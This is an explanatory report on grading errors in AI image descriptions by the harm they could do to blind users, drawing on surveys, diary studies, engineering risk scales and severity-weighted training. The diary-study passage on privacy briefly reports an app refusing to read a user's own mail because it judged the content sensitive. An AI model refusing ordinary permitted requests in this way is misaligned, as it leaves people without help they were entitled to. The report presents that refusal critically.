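# Grading errors in AI image and scene descriptions by their potential harm to users

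## Why counting errors does not measure harm

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can give it a photograph of a kitchen and ask for a description, then ask what temperature the oven dial shows. Phone apps such as Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI use such models. Many of their users are blind or have low vision. They take a photograph, listen to the description and act on it.

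Such a model has three main components (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*). A vision encoder turns the image into numbers, an alignment network converts those numbers into a form that a language model can process, and the language model generates the text piece by piece. The wording therefore depends partly on the picture and partly on which words usually go together in the training data. Sometimes the model writes a word because it usually follows the others, even though the picture barely supports it. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a caption that put a fork beside a plate of broccoli. The photograph gave little support for a fork, but "fork" is a very likely word after "a plate of food with broccoli and a".

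Researchers call the fork a hallucination, a statement in a description that the image does not support. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (Sanogo and Ardiccioni, 2025) lists wrong properties, made-up spatial relations and incorrect counts as hallucinations, along with invented objects. An omission leaves out something visible and relevant to the user. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users about AI descriptions of household products. The error respondents met most often was the omission of critical information, such as a brand name or the ingredients.

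The harm an error can do depends on what the person is using the description for. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, a report from the American Foundation for the Blind, analysed answers from 290 blind and low-vision users of AI visual descriptions in the United States. Of these, 93% used the tools to read text, 78% to describe photos, 78% to describe scenes and 76% to get details about an object, such as what is in a can. About half used them every day. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks and collected 551 diary entries. Participants used an AI description app to identify medicines, confirm doses, look for allergens and judge whether food was done. One used it to check on his guide dog while he exercised. A mistake about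 the dog's posture and a mistake about a dose would each count as one hallucination, though they are not equally harmful.

### How the standard measures count

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the best-known counting measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It works on MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked and named the objects. A program goes through a caption, picks out every word that names one of 80 object types and maps synonyms onto them, so that "player" counts as "person". It then checks each object against the human annotations and human-written captions for the same photograph. Two fractions come out:

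$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

In one of the paper's examples, a caption describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the photograph shows no bench. One of the three objects mentioned (woman, phone, bench) is absent, so the first fraction is 0.33. The caption's only sentence contains a hallucinated object, so the second fraction is 1.00.

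Each hallucinated object adds one to the top of the first fraction, whatever the object is and however someone might act on it. Omissions add nothing. Rohrbach and colleagues acknowledged that missing a salient object is also a failure, but reasoned that captions are summaries and aren't expected to list everything. That is reasonable for a caption under a holiday photo. But because the metric ignores omissions, a model can improve its score by writing less. When Li and colleagues changed the prompt from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image", the captions of one model, mPLUG-Owl, nearly tripled in length, and the share containing a hallucinated object rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. InstructBLIP, whose captions were by far the shortest, stayed below 4% under both prompts.

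Some researchers therefore report recall alongside CHAIR, as in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025). Recall is the share of annotated objects that the caption mentions, and reporting it stops a model from looking good merely because its captions are short. But recall is also a count, so missing a car lowers it as much as missing a potted plant.

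Li and colleagues built POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) because CHAIR scores depend on the prompt and the length of the description. POPE replaces the free description with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions are about objects in the image and half are about absent objects. The testers pick the absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the data set, or, in the hardest version, from objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. The score is accuracy, the share of correct answers, together with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of present objects that got a "yes". The method exposed a weakness in the models of 2023. On the random version, LLaVA answered "yes" to about 95% of the questions and reached an accuracy of 54%, when guessing would give about 50%.

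POPE does register one kind of omission, because it marks a model wrong for answering "no" about an object that is present. But it too counts every wrong answer equally, and Li and colleagues left attributes, numbers and positions to future work. *H-POPE* (2024) calls the original measure coarse-grained and extends it using annotations of object attributes. Both older measures remain in use. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) reports CHAIR, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) reports POPE. Counting errors equally is sensible for testing whether a model invents objects, which is what both measures were built to do, but it becomes a problem when someone reads the result as a measure of safety.

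### One crossing, five descriptions

Suppose a blind person at a crossing photographs what is ahead and asks for a description. The pedestrian signal shows stop. A scooter blocks the kerb ramp, the short slope from the pavement down to the road. Across the road is a shop with a blue awning. A model might produce any of these five descriptions.

| | Description | False statements | Relevant things left out |
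|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The pedestrian signal shows walk. A scooter is blocking the kerb ramp. The shop across the road has a blue awning." | 1 | none |
| B | "The pedestrian signal shows stop. A scooter is blocking the kerb ramp. The shop across the road has a green awning." | 1 | none |
| C | "A street with shops." | 0 | signal, scooter |
| D | "The pedestrian signal may be showing walk, but glare makes it hard to read. A scooter is blocking the kerb ramp. The shop across the road has a blue awning." | 1, if a hedged statement counts | none |
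| E | "I cannot read the signal." | 0 | scooter |

The signal forbids crossing, but description A contains a false "walk", a statement that the pedestrian may cross. This is also a confident error, a false statement with no sign of doubt. Description D makes the same false statement with a hedge, wording that marks it as uncertain. Description E is an abstention, in which the model declines to answer.

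CHAIR in its original form would count no errors in A or B, because the signal and the shop both exist and the metric's list of 80 object types does not cover what a signal shows or the colour of an awning. POPE's question would be whether the image contains a traffic light, and "yes" would be correct. A broader count that included false statements of any kind would give A and B the same score, one hallucination in three statements each.

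A pedestrian who believes description A and steps off the kerb while traffic is moving can be seriously injured. One who believes description B will, in most cases, only be wrong about an awning, and would probably lose a few minutes if they were looking for the shop with the blue awning. An error count gives A and B the same score because it records only that a statement is false, not what could happen to someone who acts on it.

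C is a worse problem for error counting than the tie between A and B. It beats both because it contains no hallucination, yet it omits the signal and the scooter in the way, which are what the pedestrian needed to know about. E also scores zero, but a pedestrian who hears it learns that the state of the signal is unknown and can wait, listen or ask someone, whereas C gives no hint that there was a signal. Adding recall would rightly rank C lower, but it would not separate A from B, which cover exactly the same things.

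A plain count has no good way to score D. D ties with A if the hedged "walk" counts as a false statement, and with a perfect description if it doesn't. Neither result looks right. Grading has to rank errors, which a count doesn't do, and even then the ranking may reflect how far each error departs from the image rather than its consequences.

### What users report

Some blind users report being hurt by mistakes in descriptions. The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 US adults between July and October 2025, about 62% of them with a disability or health condition. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, March 2026) reports the main results, and Hanuschock and Silverman (August 2026) analyzed 622 respondents who used AI visual descriptions. Of the 290 blind and low-vision users, 61 (21%) said a mistake had hurt them, compared with 29 (9%) of the 332 sighted users,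 with and without other disabilities.

One respondent used an AI tool to read and complete tax forms that did not work with a screen reader, and got information that "would have caused serious tax filing mistakes" if a human had not checked it. Another photographed a tube of topical medication, asked for the directions, and got the answer to chew four tablets twice a day. The respondent noticed the error at once because the medication was an ointment, and stopped using AI for such tasks unless a human could confirm the answer.

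In both cases somebody caught the error before it did damage, and the survey gives no count of injuries or financial losses. The question was also broad. It asked about mistakes that had hurt respondents "or made their life harder" and let them decide what that covered, so a ruined dinner could qualify. The 21% should therefore not be read as a rate of serious harm. The number of users of visual descriptions who had suffered harm from a mistake also fell from 106 in the March report to 90 in the August report, probably because the later analysis excluded people whose other answers showed that they did not use such tools.

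Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that the gap between 21% and 9% arises because blind users cannot check a description by looking. They add that blind users more often use the tools on financial or medical documents. Frequency of use must also play some part. 51% of the blind and low-vision users relied on descriptions daily, against 9% of the sighted users. Respondents were asked whether a mistake had *ever* hurt them, so those who used more descriptions had more chances to be hurt. The survey cannot separate these explanations. It covers AI users in one country, 72% of the full sample held at least a bachelor's degree, and all the answers are self-reports.

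Self-reporting could also lower the figure, because people can only report the mistakes they discover. The description of an ointment as chewable was obviously wrong, but misreading "once daily" on a label as "apply twice daily" would not have been obvious, and a person who followed that instruction might never connect the resulting rash with the app.

### When errors become rare

*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) offers the best evidence that models might stop hallucinating and leave no errors to grade. The study tested nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 images, half of them everyday photographs from MS-COCO and half film frames with complicated social situations, and sorted the mistakes by type. The older models often mentioned things that were not there, such as a frisbee. The five recent ones, which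 included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, had very few hallucinations on either set, and failures to detect or recognise objects had almost disappeared. On the film frames, their descriptions came close to the best human ones.

This is a large improvement, and a reference on description errors that relied on failure rates from 2018 or 2023 would be badly out of date. But for this report's purposes, the test was an easy one. The prompt asked for one sentence, which gives a model few chances to make a mistake, and told the recent models to leave out objects that do not help in understanding the scene. Nobody was asking about the signal, and the images were not taken by people who could not see what they were framing. Garg and colleagues tested four models on 1,859 product photographs taken by blind people. The best model identified 98% of products when the picture was clean but 75% when it had problems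 such as blur, bad framing or rotation. Those models date from early 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but the size of the drop is still a reason not to assume that results from well-composed photographs apply to a phone held up at a kerb.

A test on 200 images also can't rule out rare hallucinations. If a model makes none on those images, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, using the usual 95% confidence bound. At that rate, somebody who asks for one description a day could get five or six hallucinations a year.

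How much harm five errors a year could do depends on what the errors are. One model might make a single error in a thousand descriptions of crossings, reporting a "walk" signal when there isn't one, while another makes fifty errors, all about awnings. The first has the lower error rate, but most people would rather use the second to cross the road. As models improve, serious errors may not decline at the same rate as trivial ones, and the total number of errors doesn't show whether they have.

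Murlidaran and Eckstein went beyond counting errors and measured how much each type lowered a description's similarity to the best human description of the same image. Hallucinations lowered it most, from an average of 0.71 to 0.38. But this score measures closeness in meaning, not harm, and writing "walk" in place of "stop" could endanger a pedestrian even though it changes only one word.

The diary entries that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues collected show that an AI system can be accurate on average and still make dangerous errors in daily use. Initial descriptions from GPT-4o, now an old model, averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy. But 22.2% of its answers to participants' follow-up questions were wrong, as were 34.6% of its answers to questions about text and graphics. The errors were small and hard to notice, such as a wrong address, a wrong cooking time, or a dose given as 100 mg instead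 of the 200 mg on the label.

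## How a wrong description leads to harm

If an app reads out the strength of a 200 mg tablet as 100 mg, the error can do harm only if someone acts on it. A person prescribed 200 mg may take two tablets and get double the dose. Whether that hurts them depends on the drug, their health and whether anyone catches the mistake before the next dose.

### From the sentence to the injury

The false "walk" in description A injures someone only if every event in a similar sequence happens. The model outputs "walk" while the signal shows stop. The pedestrian does not notice the error, perhaps because a lull in the traffic means nothing they hear contradicts it. They step off the kerb as a car is coming. The driver cannot brake in time, the pedestrian cannot get back to the kerb, and the car hits them.

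Safety analysts summarise a chain like this as expected harm, the average loss over many repetitions. For descriptions, with P standing for probability, it is

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_{\text{errors}} P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{user acts on it}) \times P(\text{loss given the act}) \times \text{size of loss}$$

The sum includes every error a model could make in a description. The second factor covers two steps of the chain, since the user has to miss the error and then act on it. Acting on a description as if it were true is called reliance. Higher detectability, meaning a greater chance that the user notices the error before harm occurs, lowers this factor. The third factor also covers two steps, since a hazard has to be present and the user has to be unable to recover.

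All the inputs in the calculation below for descriptions A and B are assumptions, chosen only to show how the formula works. The unit of loss is a five-minute detour. A serious injury counts as 100,000 detours, or a little under a year of lost time.

| Assumed value | A: false "walk" | B: wrong awning colour |
|---|---|---|
| P(error), per description | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| P(user does not notice) | 0.5 | 1 |
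| P(user acts, not having noticed) | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| P(hazard present) | 0.1 (a car is coming) | 0.5 (this is the shop they want) |
| P(user cannot recover) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Size of loss | 100,000 | 1 |
| **Expected harm per description** | **0.4** | **0.000025** |

On these numbers, the false "walk" is 16,000 times as harmful as the wrong awning. The exact ratio isn't meaningful, but only a very large change in the estimates would reverse the ranking. If an injury counted for a hundredth as much, the false "walk" would still be 160 times as harmful. And if the model got the awning wrong in every description, the expected harm would be 0.025, a sixteenth of the harm from one false "walk" per thousand descriptions.

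The result for A depends much more on the user. A pedestrian who listens carefully and notices 99 out of 100 false "walks" faces one-fiftieth of the expected harm faced by someone who notices only half. The same model can therefore be far more dangerous to one person than to another, even with the same error rate.

Someone grading a single error already knows that it happened, so they can omit P(error), which leaves 400 for A and 0.025 for B. The error rate is needed to estimate how risky a model is overall, but it doesn't affect how severe a single error is.

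The formula also covers omissions. A pedestrian can act on description C, "A street with shops", as though there were no signal and no scooter. The formula leaves out what the user gains from correct descriptions, so a high value is a reason to worry about a model's errors but doesn't show that the user would be safer with no description.

### Whether people notice the error

A test on stored photographs can estimate only P(error), because the other factors in the formula depend on people and places. Researchers have some evidence on whether users notice errors, mostly from small studies.

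*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) comes closest to measuring how often users detect errors. Twelve blind participants used a phone app that recognised 15 packaged products, including diced tomatoes, oregano and two flavours of sparkling water. Each participant photographed every product twice at home, listened to the label the app announced, and said whether it was right. The app was right 76% of the time. Participants caught 49% of its mistakes on average, but this rate varied widely between individuals, and they did no better the second time.

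The task was easy in some ways, because the participants knew they were looking for errors and had heard the list of 15 products beforehand. It was also hard, because Coca-Cola and Diet Coke come in cans that feel the same. The app was an image classifier that announced only a product name, which is much simpler than a description from a current model. "About half" is therefore a reasonable figure for groceries in 2024, but it can't be applied to a pedestrian signal, which users can't pick up and feel, though they may hear the traffic.

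Users usually notice an error when it clashes with something they already know. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people about how they check the output of such apps. Participants were used to text readers that turn "dot com" into "dot corn", and corrected this without thinking, since no web address ends that way. But one participant's app misread the date 10/01 on a work document as October 1st instead of January 10th, and the sentence sounded normal. Another participant used Be My AI in a bar they knew well and heard it list brands that the bar did not sell, but someone on a first visit would have had no reason to doubt the list.

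Vision-language models write fluently, so their errors are probably plausible, like the wrong date, rather than obvious, like "dot corn". The diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues supports this. Of the 549 questions that the photograph contained enough information to answer, the GPT-4o application answered 79 entirely falsely and 43 with a mix of true and false information, so 22.2% of the answers were at least partly false. When text was unreadable, the application tended to give a confident-sounding answer anyway. It declined mostly when it classified the content as sensitive.

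Participants nevertheless trusted what they heard. Their mean rating was 3.76 out of 5, between "somewhat trustworthy" and "trustworthy", and only 26 of the 446 rated entries fell below the midpoint. The low ratings typically came from people who had found the mistake immediately, by acting on the answer or by asking someone who could see. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had any blue mould. The application replied that none was visible, but a friend nearby saw the mould. Without the friend, the participant would presumably have given that answer a normal trust rating.

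These figures do not give a detection rate, because participants rated whole entries, an entry could contain several answers, and about a fifth of entries lacked a completed survey. Trust also differs from reliance. The researchers had told participants not to base critical decisions on the application alone, which made the study safer but less informative about what people do without such a warning. All 20 participants were experienced users, and the model dates from August 2024.

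Trust had also risen since the same group's earlier diary study, which used older captioning software. Converted to a four-point scale, the mean rose from 2.43 to 3.07. It is sensible for users to trust better descriptions more, but this means that as P(error) in the formula falls, P(user acts on it) is likely to rise. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking after a run of accurate answers. If a model makes half as many errors but users check half as often, some of the safety gain is lost.

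### Checking more when more is at stake

Most people do not check everything. In nine of the 20 person-app pairings that Hong and Kacorri's 12 participants described, the person said they never verified the output. Some trusted the app. Others thought errors were easy to spot, which is hard to reconcile with the 49%, although they may have been thinking of text full of obvious misreadings.

Participants cared more about errors in bills, banknotes and expiry dates. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same from interviews with six blind or low-vision people. One would double-check a medicine but did not care whether a can of soda was Coke or Pepsi. Another would give up on an app that was behaving oddly and call a human volunteer if the task involved documents or money.

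So the factors in the formula are not independent. If people check medicines more carefully than soda, the probability of acting on an error falls as the possible loss grows, and expected harm rises less steeply than the loss itself. This doesn't justify leniency about grave errors, because people who want to check a description can't always do so. The people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed shook cans to hear what was inside, felt a shirt's fabric to identify it, asked a colleague, or scanned the page again with a different device. None of these methods helps much with a signal on the far side of a road when the only other person around is in a hurry.

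Some checks are also weaker than they seem. One of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees took three or four photographs from different angles and believed the answer if it stayed the same. This guards against a blurred or badly framed picture but does little against a mistake the model makes consistently, such as confusing two similar packages. Another interviewee scanned the barcode first and then compared the result with the description, which is better because the barcode provides separate evidence.

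Sakib and colleagues also noticed that when the app got something wrong, interviewees tended to blame themselves, suspecting the lighting, the distance or their aim. They will often be right, because models do much worse on blurred and badly framed photographs. But a person who blames their photography for a detail the model invented learns to take better pictures and doesn't learn to doubt the model. Six interviews can show that this happens, but not how common it is. If it is common, users would also underreport AI mistakes, because they would count some of them as their own.

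*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 418 interactions collected from 11 blind people using Be My AI. One need that emerged from participants' reflections was a way to verify descriptions in high-stakes situations.

### The same error in different places

The size of the loss depends on where the user is. In an online survey reported in *Not All Errors are Created Equal* (2016), 41 blind people judged three types of error that an indoor navigation aid might make. Their acceptance varied with the type of error and with the social and physical setting. *Embracing Errors* (Abdolrahmani, Easley and colleagues, 2017) examined the effect of context in more depth. According to Alharbi and colleagues, it found that blind people would accept low-risk errors but not errors that could expose them to social stigma, such as mislabelling a men's or women's toilet.

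If a navigation aid confuses two neighbouring doors, its description is equally inaccurate whether they lead to meeting rooms or toilets, but the consequences for the person who opens the door differ. A grader who sees only the description and the photograph may be unable to tell how the error will affect the user. A severity grade therefore needs a stated situation: who is asking, where they are, and what they are about to do. In the crossing scene, a wrong awning colour is trivial, but it would matter more to someone who had arranged to be picked up under the blue awning.

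Whether people accept an error is good evidence of how badly an embarrassing error affects the person it happens to, which outsiders tend to misjudge. But acceptance is not a measure of harm, because people can put up with an error whose harm they underestimate, and a survey about imagined errors records only how respondents expect to feel.

### Ranks in place of probabilities

Nobody has measured most of the probabilities in the formula, for crossings or for medicine labels. Engineers and hospitals often lack such measurements too, so they rate each factor on an ordered scale. Three widely used schemes cover different parts of the chain.

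| Part of the chain | ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | Failure mode and effects analysis | NCC MERP index (medication) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the error happens | no rating | occurrence | no rating |
| Whether someone notices in time | part of controllability | detection | whether the error reached the patient |
| Whether a hazard is present | exposure | no separate rating | no separate rating |
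| Whether people can still prevent harm | controllability | no separate rating | whether staff had to step in |
| Size of the loss | severity of possible injury | severity of possible effect | harm that actually followed |

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers pair a malfunction, such as unintended braking, with a driving situation and rate the pair on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often vehicles are in that situation. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid the harm. A table converts the three ratings into a safety level from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements. Only S3 with E4 and C3 leads to D, and each step down on any scale lowers the level by one. Anything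 below A needs only ordinary quality management.

Under this scheme, a false "walk" at the crossing would be S3. Its exposure would depend on how often the user crosses at signals, and its controllability on whether the pedestrian or an approaching driver could still prevent a collision. The awning error would be S0, and the standard requires no further rating for S0. The scheme doesn't rate how often a malfunction occurs. Engineers use it to determine how strictly they must guard against the malfunction, assuming it happens. Similarly, someone grading a description starts with an error that the model has already made.

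Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, does include frequency. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* describes the version that hospitals use, which begins with choosing a high-risk process and a team from several disciplines. The team draws the process as a flowchart and identifies the ways it can fail, with their causes and effects. It then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability of occurrence and detectability, where a high detectability score means that the failure is hard to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number from 1 to 1,000, and starts with the failures that have the highest numbers.

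Although this resembles the expected-harm formula, multiplying the ratings can set the wrong priorities. Suppose a team rates a false "walk" 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence because the model seldom makes this error, and 3 for detection because traffic noise often alerts the user. Its score is 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, while a misread bus number scores 4 × 5 × 4 = 80. The team would work on bus numbers first, even though a wrong bus number, unlike a false "walk", usually can't kill anyone.

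That order may be right, because a rare failure that people easily notice can carry less expected harm than a milder one that happens all the time. But the product can't show whether it is. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, warned against using the product to decide which problem to work on, and a later article in Quality Digest explains the mathematical fault. The scores are ranks, which put failures in order but don't define the distances between them, and multiplication needs those distances. For example, multiplying these scores makes a death count as two and a half times as bad as a missed bus.

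The order of the two failures depends on the spacing assumed between ranks. If each step up a scale means a doubling, ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for 1, 2, 4 and 8, and rank 10 stands for 512. The false "walk" then scores 512 × 2 × 4 = 4,096 and the bus number scores 8 × 16 × 8 = 1,024. This reverses their order, even though both failures keep the same ranks.

Very different failures can also get the same score. A failure that could be fatal, with a severity of 10, an occurrence of 1 and a detection score of 6, gets 60, and so does one that barely matters, with a severity of 1, an occurrence of 6 and a detection score of 10. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* lists this flaw along with the misuse of ranks.

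The ISO 26262 table avoids part of this problem. Each step on any scale moves the safety level by one, so the table in effect adds the ranks. Adding ranks makes sense if each step multiplies the underlying quantity by a similar ratio, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers. The standard's guidance comes close to this pattern for exposure, where E3 means roughly 1% to 10% of operating time and E4 means more than 10%, but the severity levels have no such spacing. A potentially fatal hazard can also still fall below level A if the situation is very rare and most people could avoid the harm.

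Car makers have changed FMEA as well. The joint handbook of AIAG and VDA, the American and German industry groups, replaces the product of the three ratings with a table in which users look up their combination. According to the equipment vendor Sensemore, the purpose is to ensure that a high severity "cannot be multiplied away". Graders of image descriptions could likewise record severity separately from any judgement about frequency or detectability, so that readers can see a fatal error even when it is rare.

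### Grading what happened or what could have happened

The *Index for Categorizing Medication Errors* (2022), from the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), deals with actual harm, whereas ISO 26262 and FMEA deal with possible harm. The index has nine categories. Category A covers circumstances that could cause an error, and B covers errors that never reached the patient. In C, the error reached the patient but did no harm, and in D, the patient needed monitoring or treatment to make sure it did none. E is temporary harm, and F is temporary harm that led to a hospital stay. G is permanent harm, H means that staff had to keep the patient alive, for example by resuscitation, and I is death.

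Staff find the category by answering a series of yes/no questions, which NCC MERP's *Index for Categorizing Medication Errors Algorithm* (2001) arranges as a flowchart. The questions include whether an error occurred, whether it reached the patient, and whether it contributed to a death. Because these are questions about facts, two people with the same records should mostly choose the same category. According to a note on the flowchart, an error of omission does reach the patient. By that reasoning, the error in description C reached the pedestrian, even though the word "signal" never appears in the description.

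The index grades errors by their outcome, which is a serious drawback for testing models. Suppose two people hear "100 mg" for a 200 mg tablet and both take a double dose. One feels nothing (category C), while the other spends a night in hospital (category F). The model made the same mistake in both cases, and the difference came from the patients. Grading by outcome works for incident reports, where the aim is to learn from what happened, but a test on stored photographs has no outcomes to grade because nobody acts on the descriptions.

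Graders then have to decide which possible outcome counts. If they use the worst one imaginable, they will rate nearly every error as potentially fatal, since even a person looking for a green awning could wander into the road. If they use the most likely one, they may rate a false "walk" as harmless, because most people who step off a kerb at the wrong moment are not hit. The assumed chance of injury for a pedestrian who acts on the false "walk" is 1% in the table above. A workable rule has to lie between the two, such as using the worst outcome that could credibly follow if the user acts on the description as they said they would. Graders may still disagree about what is credible, but under this rule they would treat the false "walk" as potentially fatal without doing the same for the awning error.

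### Kinds of harm

The worked example measured a detour and an injury in the same unit, which was convenient but is hard to justify for some harms.

The most obvious kind of harm is physical, such as the collision at the crossing or the illness that mouldy cheese might cause. Medical harm is physical too, but it comes through treatment, often appears late and depends on the patient's condition, so a grader may need a pharmacist's knowledge to assess it. Financial harm can follow from a misread amount on a utility bill, or from mistakes on a tax form like those one survey respondent narrowly avoided.

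Privacy harm is different because an accurate description can cause it. In the diary study, 91 of the 551 entries (16.5%) contained sensitive content, such as medical and financial information or people's faces. The application read out one participant's letter in full, including details of his salary payments, and refused to read similar details for another participant. Reading out the salary letter involved no error to grade, but it could have done harm if other people had overheard it, for example on a crowded bus. The refusal protected nobody, because the participant wanted to read their own mail. False descriptions can also expose people, for example if a user posts a photograph online after being wrongly told that it shows no address.

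Dignity harm arises when a description demeans or misrepresents someone. One participant in the interviews by Alharbi and colleagues had a T-shirt showing an Apsara, a crowned female figure from Cambodian dance, and an app described the figure as an animal. In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen reader users who were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, non-binary or transgender. These participants wanted more detail about people's appearance than descriptions usually offered, and care in how race, gender and disability were described. Both wishes matter for grading, because a model that never mentions appearance avoids misgendering anyone but withholds what these users asked for. A wrong description may also harm the person in the photograph, who never chose to use the app.

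### One scale or several

The main argument for a common scale is that somebody has to choose between models anyway. If one model misreads more doses and another exposes more private information, a hospital or app developer that picks one has weighed the two kinds of harm against each other, even if only implicitly. Without an explicit scale, people often just count errors. There is also a precedent in NCC MERP, which defines harm as impairment of "physical, emotional, or psychological function", or pain resulting from it, and grades all of it on one scale.

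The upper categories of that scale are defined by bodily outcomes, namely a hospital stay, an intervention to sustain life, or death. Emotional harm satisfies the definition of harm but has few ways to reach them. A similar scale for image descriptions would probably put the wrong toilet door near the bottom, next to the awning, although blind people have singled out errors like the toilet door as unacceptable.

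There is no agreed way to weigh different kinds of harm against each other. Deciding how many misgendered strangers equal one broken leg is a value judgement, and the people who design evaluations are rarely the ones who bear the harm. Adding up harms also means that if a serious injury counts as much as 100,000 detours, then 100,001 detours rank as worse than the injury. Some people will accept this because small losses to many people are real losses. Others will think that no number of detours could outweigh an injury, and no finite weight can satisfy them, because enough detours would always exceed it.

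The arguments against a common scale are strong enough that graders should not start with one. They can record the kind of harm and its level separately, so that a serious privacy harm stays visible as one. Physical and medical harms can reasonably share a scale from the beginning, because both end in injury or illness, which medicine has long ranked. Anyone who needs a single number can combine the separate grades using published weights, and a reader who thinks dignity counts for more can recalculate it with different weights.

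## Severity scales that measure distance from the image

Hallucination researchers already grade errors by "severity", but their scales measure how far a statement departs from the image or how firmly the model asserts it. The grade doesn't depend on what happens to someone who relies on the statement, even on scales that seem suited to grading descriptions of a street crossing.

### Minor, moderate and major

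In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) objected that existing work often treated all hallucinations equally. They wanted training to correct invented objects before wrong colours, so they graded the severity of hallucination in each sentence of a response, with 0 meaning none.

| Grade | Meaning | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
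| Minor (1) | A small detail is wrong, and the overall picture of the scene survives | slight colour variations, small inaccuracies in size |
| Moderate (2) | A noticeable detail is wrong, but the viewer still understands the scene | a misplaced object outside the focus, a wrong attribute of a secondary element |
| Major (3) | A serious error or invention changes the viewer's understanding of the scene | an invented central object, a misrepresented main activity |

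The grader's instructions include a description of a tennis player as a worked example. Placing her on a tennis court when she is in a stadium is a major error. Calling her tank top a shirt or putting the racket in the wrong hand is a moderate error, and calling blue chairs green is a minor one. These grades suit a reader who wants to know what the picture looks like as a whole.

OpenAI's GPT-4 graded descriptions by comparing them with phrases people had written about regions of the photograph. A grader using this method can catch a false "walk" only if one of the phrases includes what the signal showed. GPT-4V graded answers to reasoning questions. For each error, the grader also recorded a type (object, attribute or relationship) and a reason for the grade. The grading cost less than $600, while an earlier project had spent $3,000 to collect 10,000 human preferences.

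### Training on the grades

Xiao and colleagues used the annotations to train a detector that finds and grades errors in new responses. Another model then rewrites each faulty response without the errors. This produces pairs in which the model being trained should prefer the corrected response to the original.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train on such pairs. Let *c* be the change, since training began, in the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the corrected response, and *r* the same change for the original. Training minimises

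$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(c - r)\big)$$

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed setting. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the correction over the original. Every pair has the same weight, whether the original invented a person or got a colour wrong. Xiao and colleagues therefore multiplied *r* by *S*, the average severity of the sentences in the original:

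$$L_{\text{severity}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(c - S\,r)\big)$$

In an earlier version of their paper, they reported results for LLaVA-1.5, an open model. Before training, 46.3% of its responses on the Object HalBench test contained an invented object. Ordinary DPO lowered this to 6.7%, and the severity-weighted version lowered it to 5.3%. On another test, AMBER, the share of responses with hallucinations fell from 36.4% to 15.5% with ordinary DPO and to 13.4% with the severity-weighted version. The severity weights helped a little, but most of the improvement came with ordinary DPO.

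Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, reused the published annotations and 8,386 of the pairs to train a smaller LLaVA-1.5. Besides ordinary DPO and the weighted version, they tested a severity margin:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(c - r - \lambda S/3)\big)$$

In the margin runs, the model has to favour the correction by a wider margin when the original contained worse errors. Two language models acting as judges first checked whether each correction was better than the original, and a pair stayed in if either judge approved it. LLaVA tried to repair the rejected corrections, and those that passed a further check went back in. In one of the two runs, the judges also received two worked examples.

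| | Invented objects (Object HalBench) | Hallucinations (AMBER) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.0% | 35.9% |
| Ordinary DPO | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| Severity-weighted DPO | 38.0% | 25.1% |
| Severity margin, judges without examples | 36.0% | 25.5% |
| Severity margin, judges with examples | 40.3% | 26.9% |

Ordinary DPO, which ignores severity, did about as well as the methods that use it. The differences are small, and Alqahtani and colleagues reported no confidence intervals or repeated runs. The margin runs also used a different set of pairs, so even a clear advantage could have come from the checking. After training, coverage fell from 51.7% to around 50% in all four versions, so they may have avoided some hallucinations by describing less of each image.

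The settings explain why using severity in the margin made so little difference. With β at 0.1 and λ at 0.5, an original graded 3 has only about 1.7% more influence on the model than one graded 1 at the start of training, when *c* and *r* are both zero. For pairs with the same gap, the difference cannot exceed about 3.4%. These experiments therefore barely tested whether giving severity substantial weight would change what a model learns.

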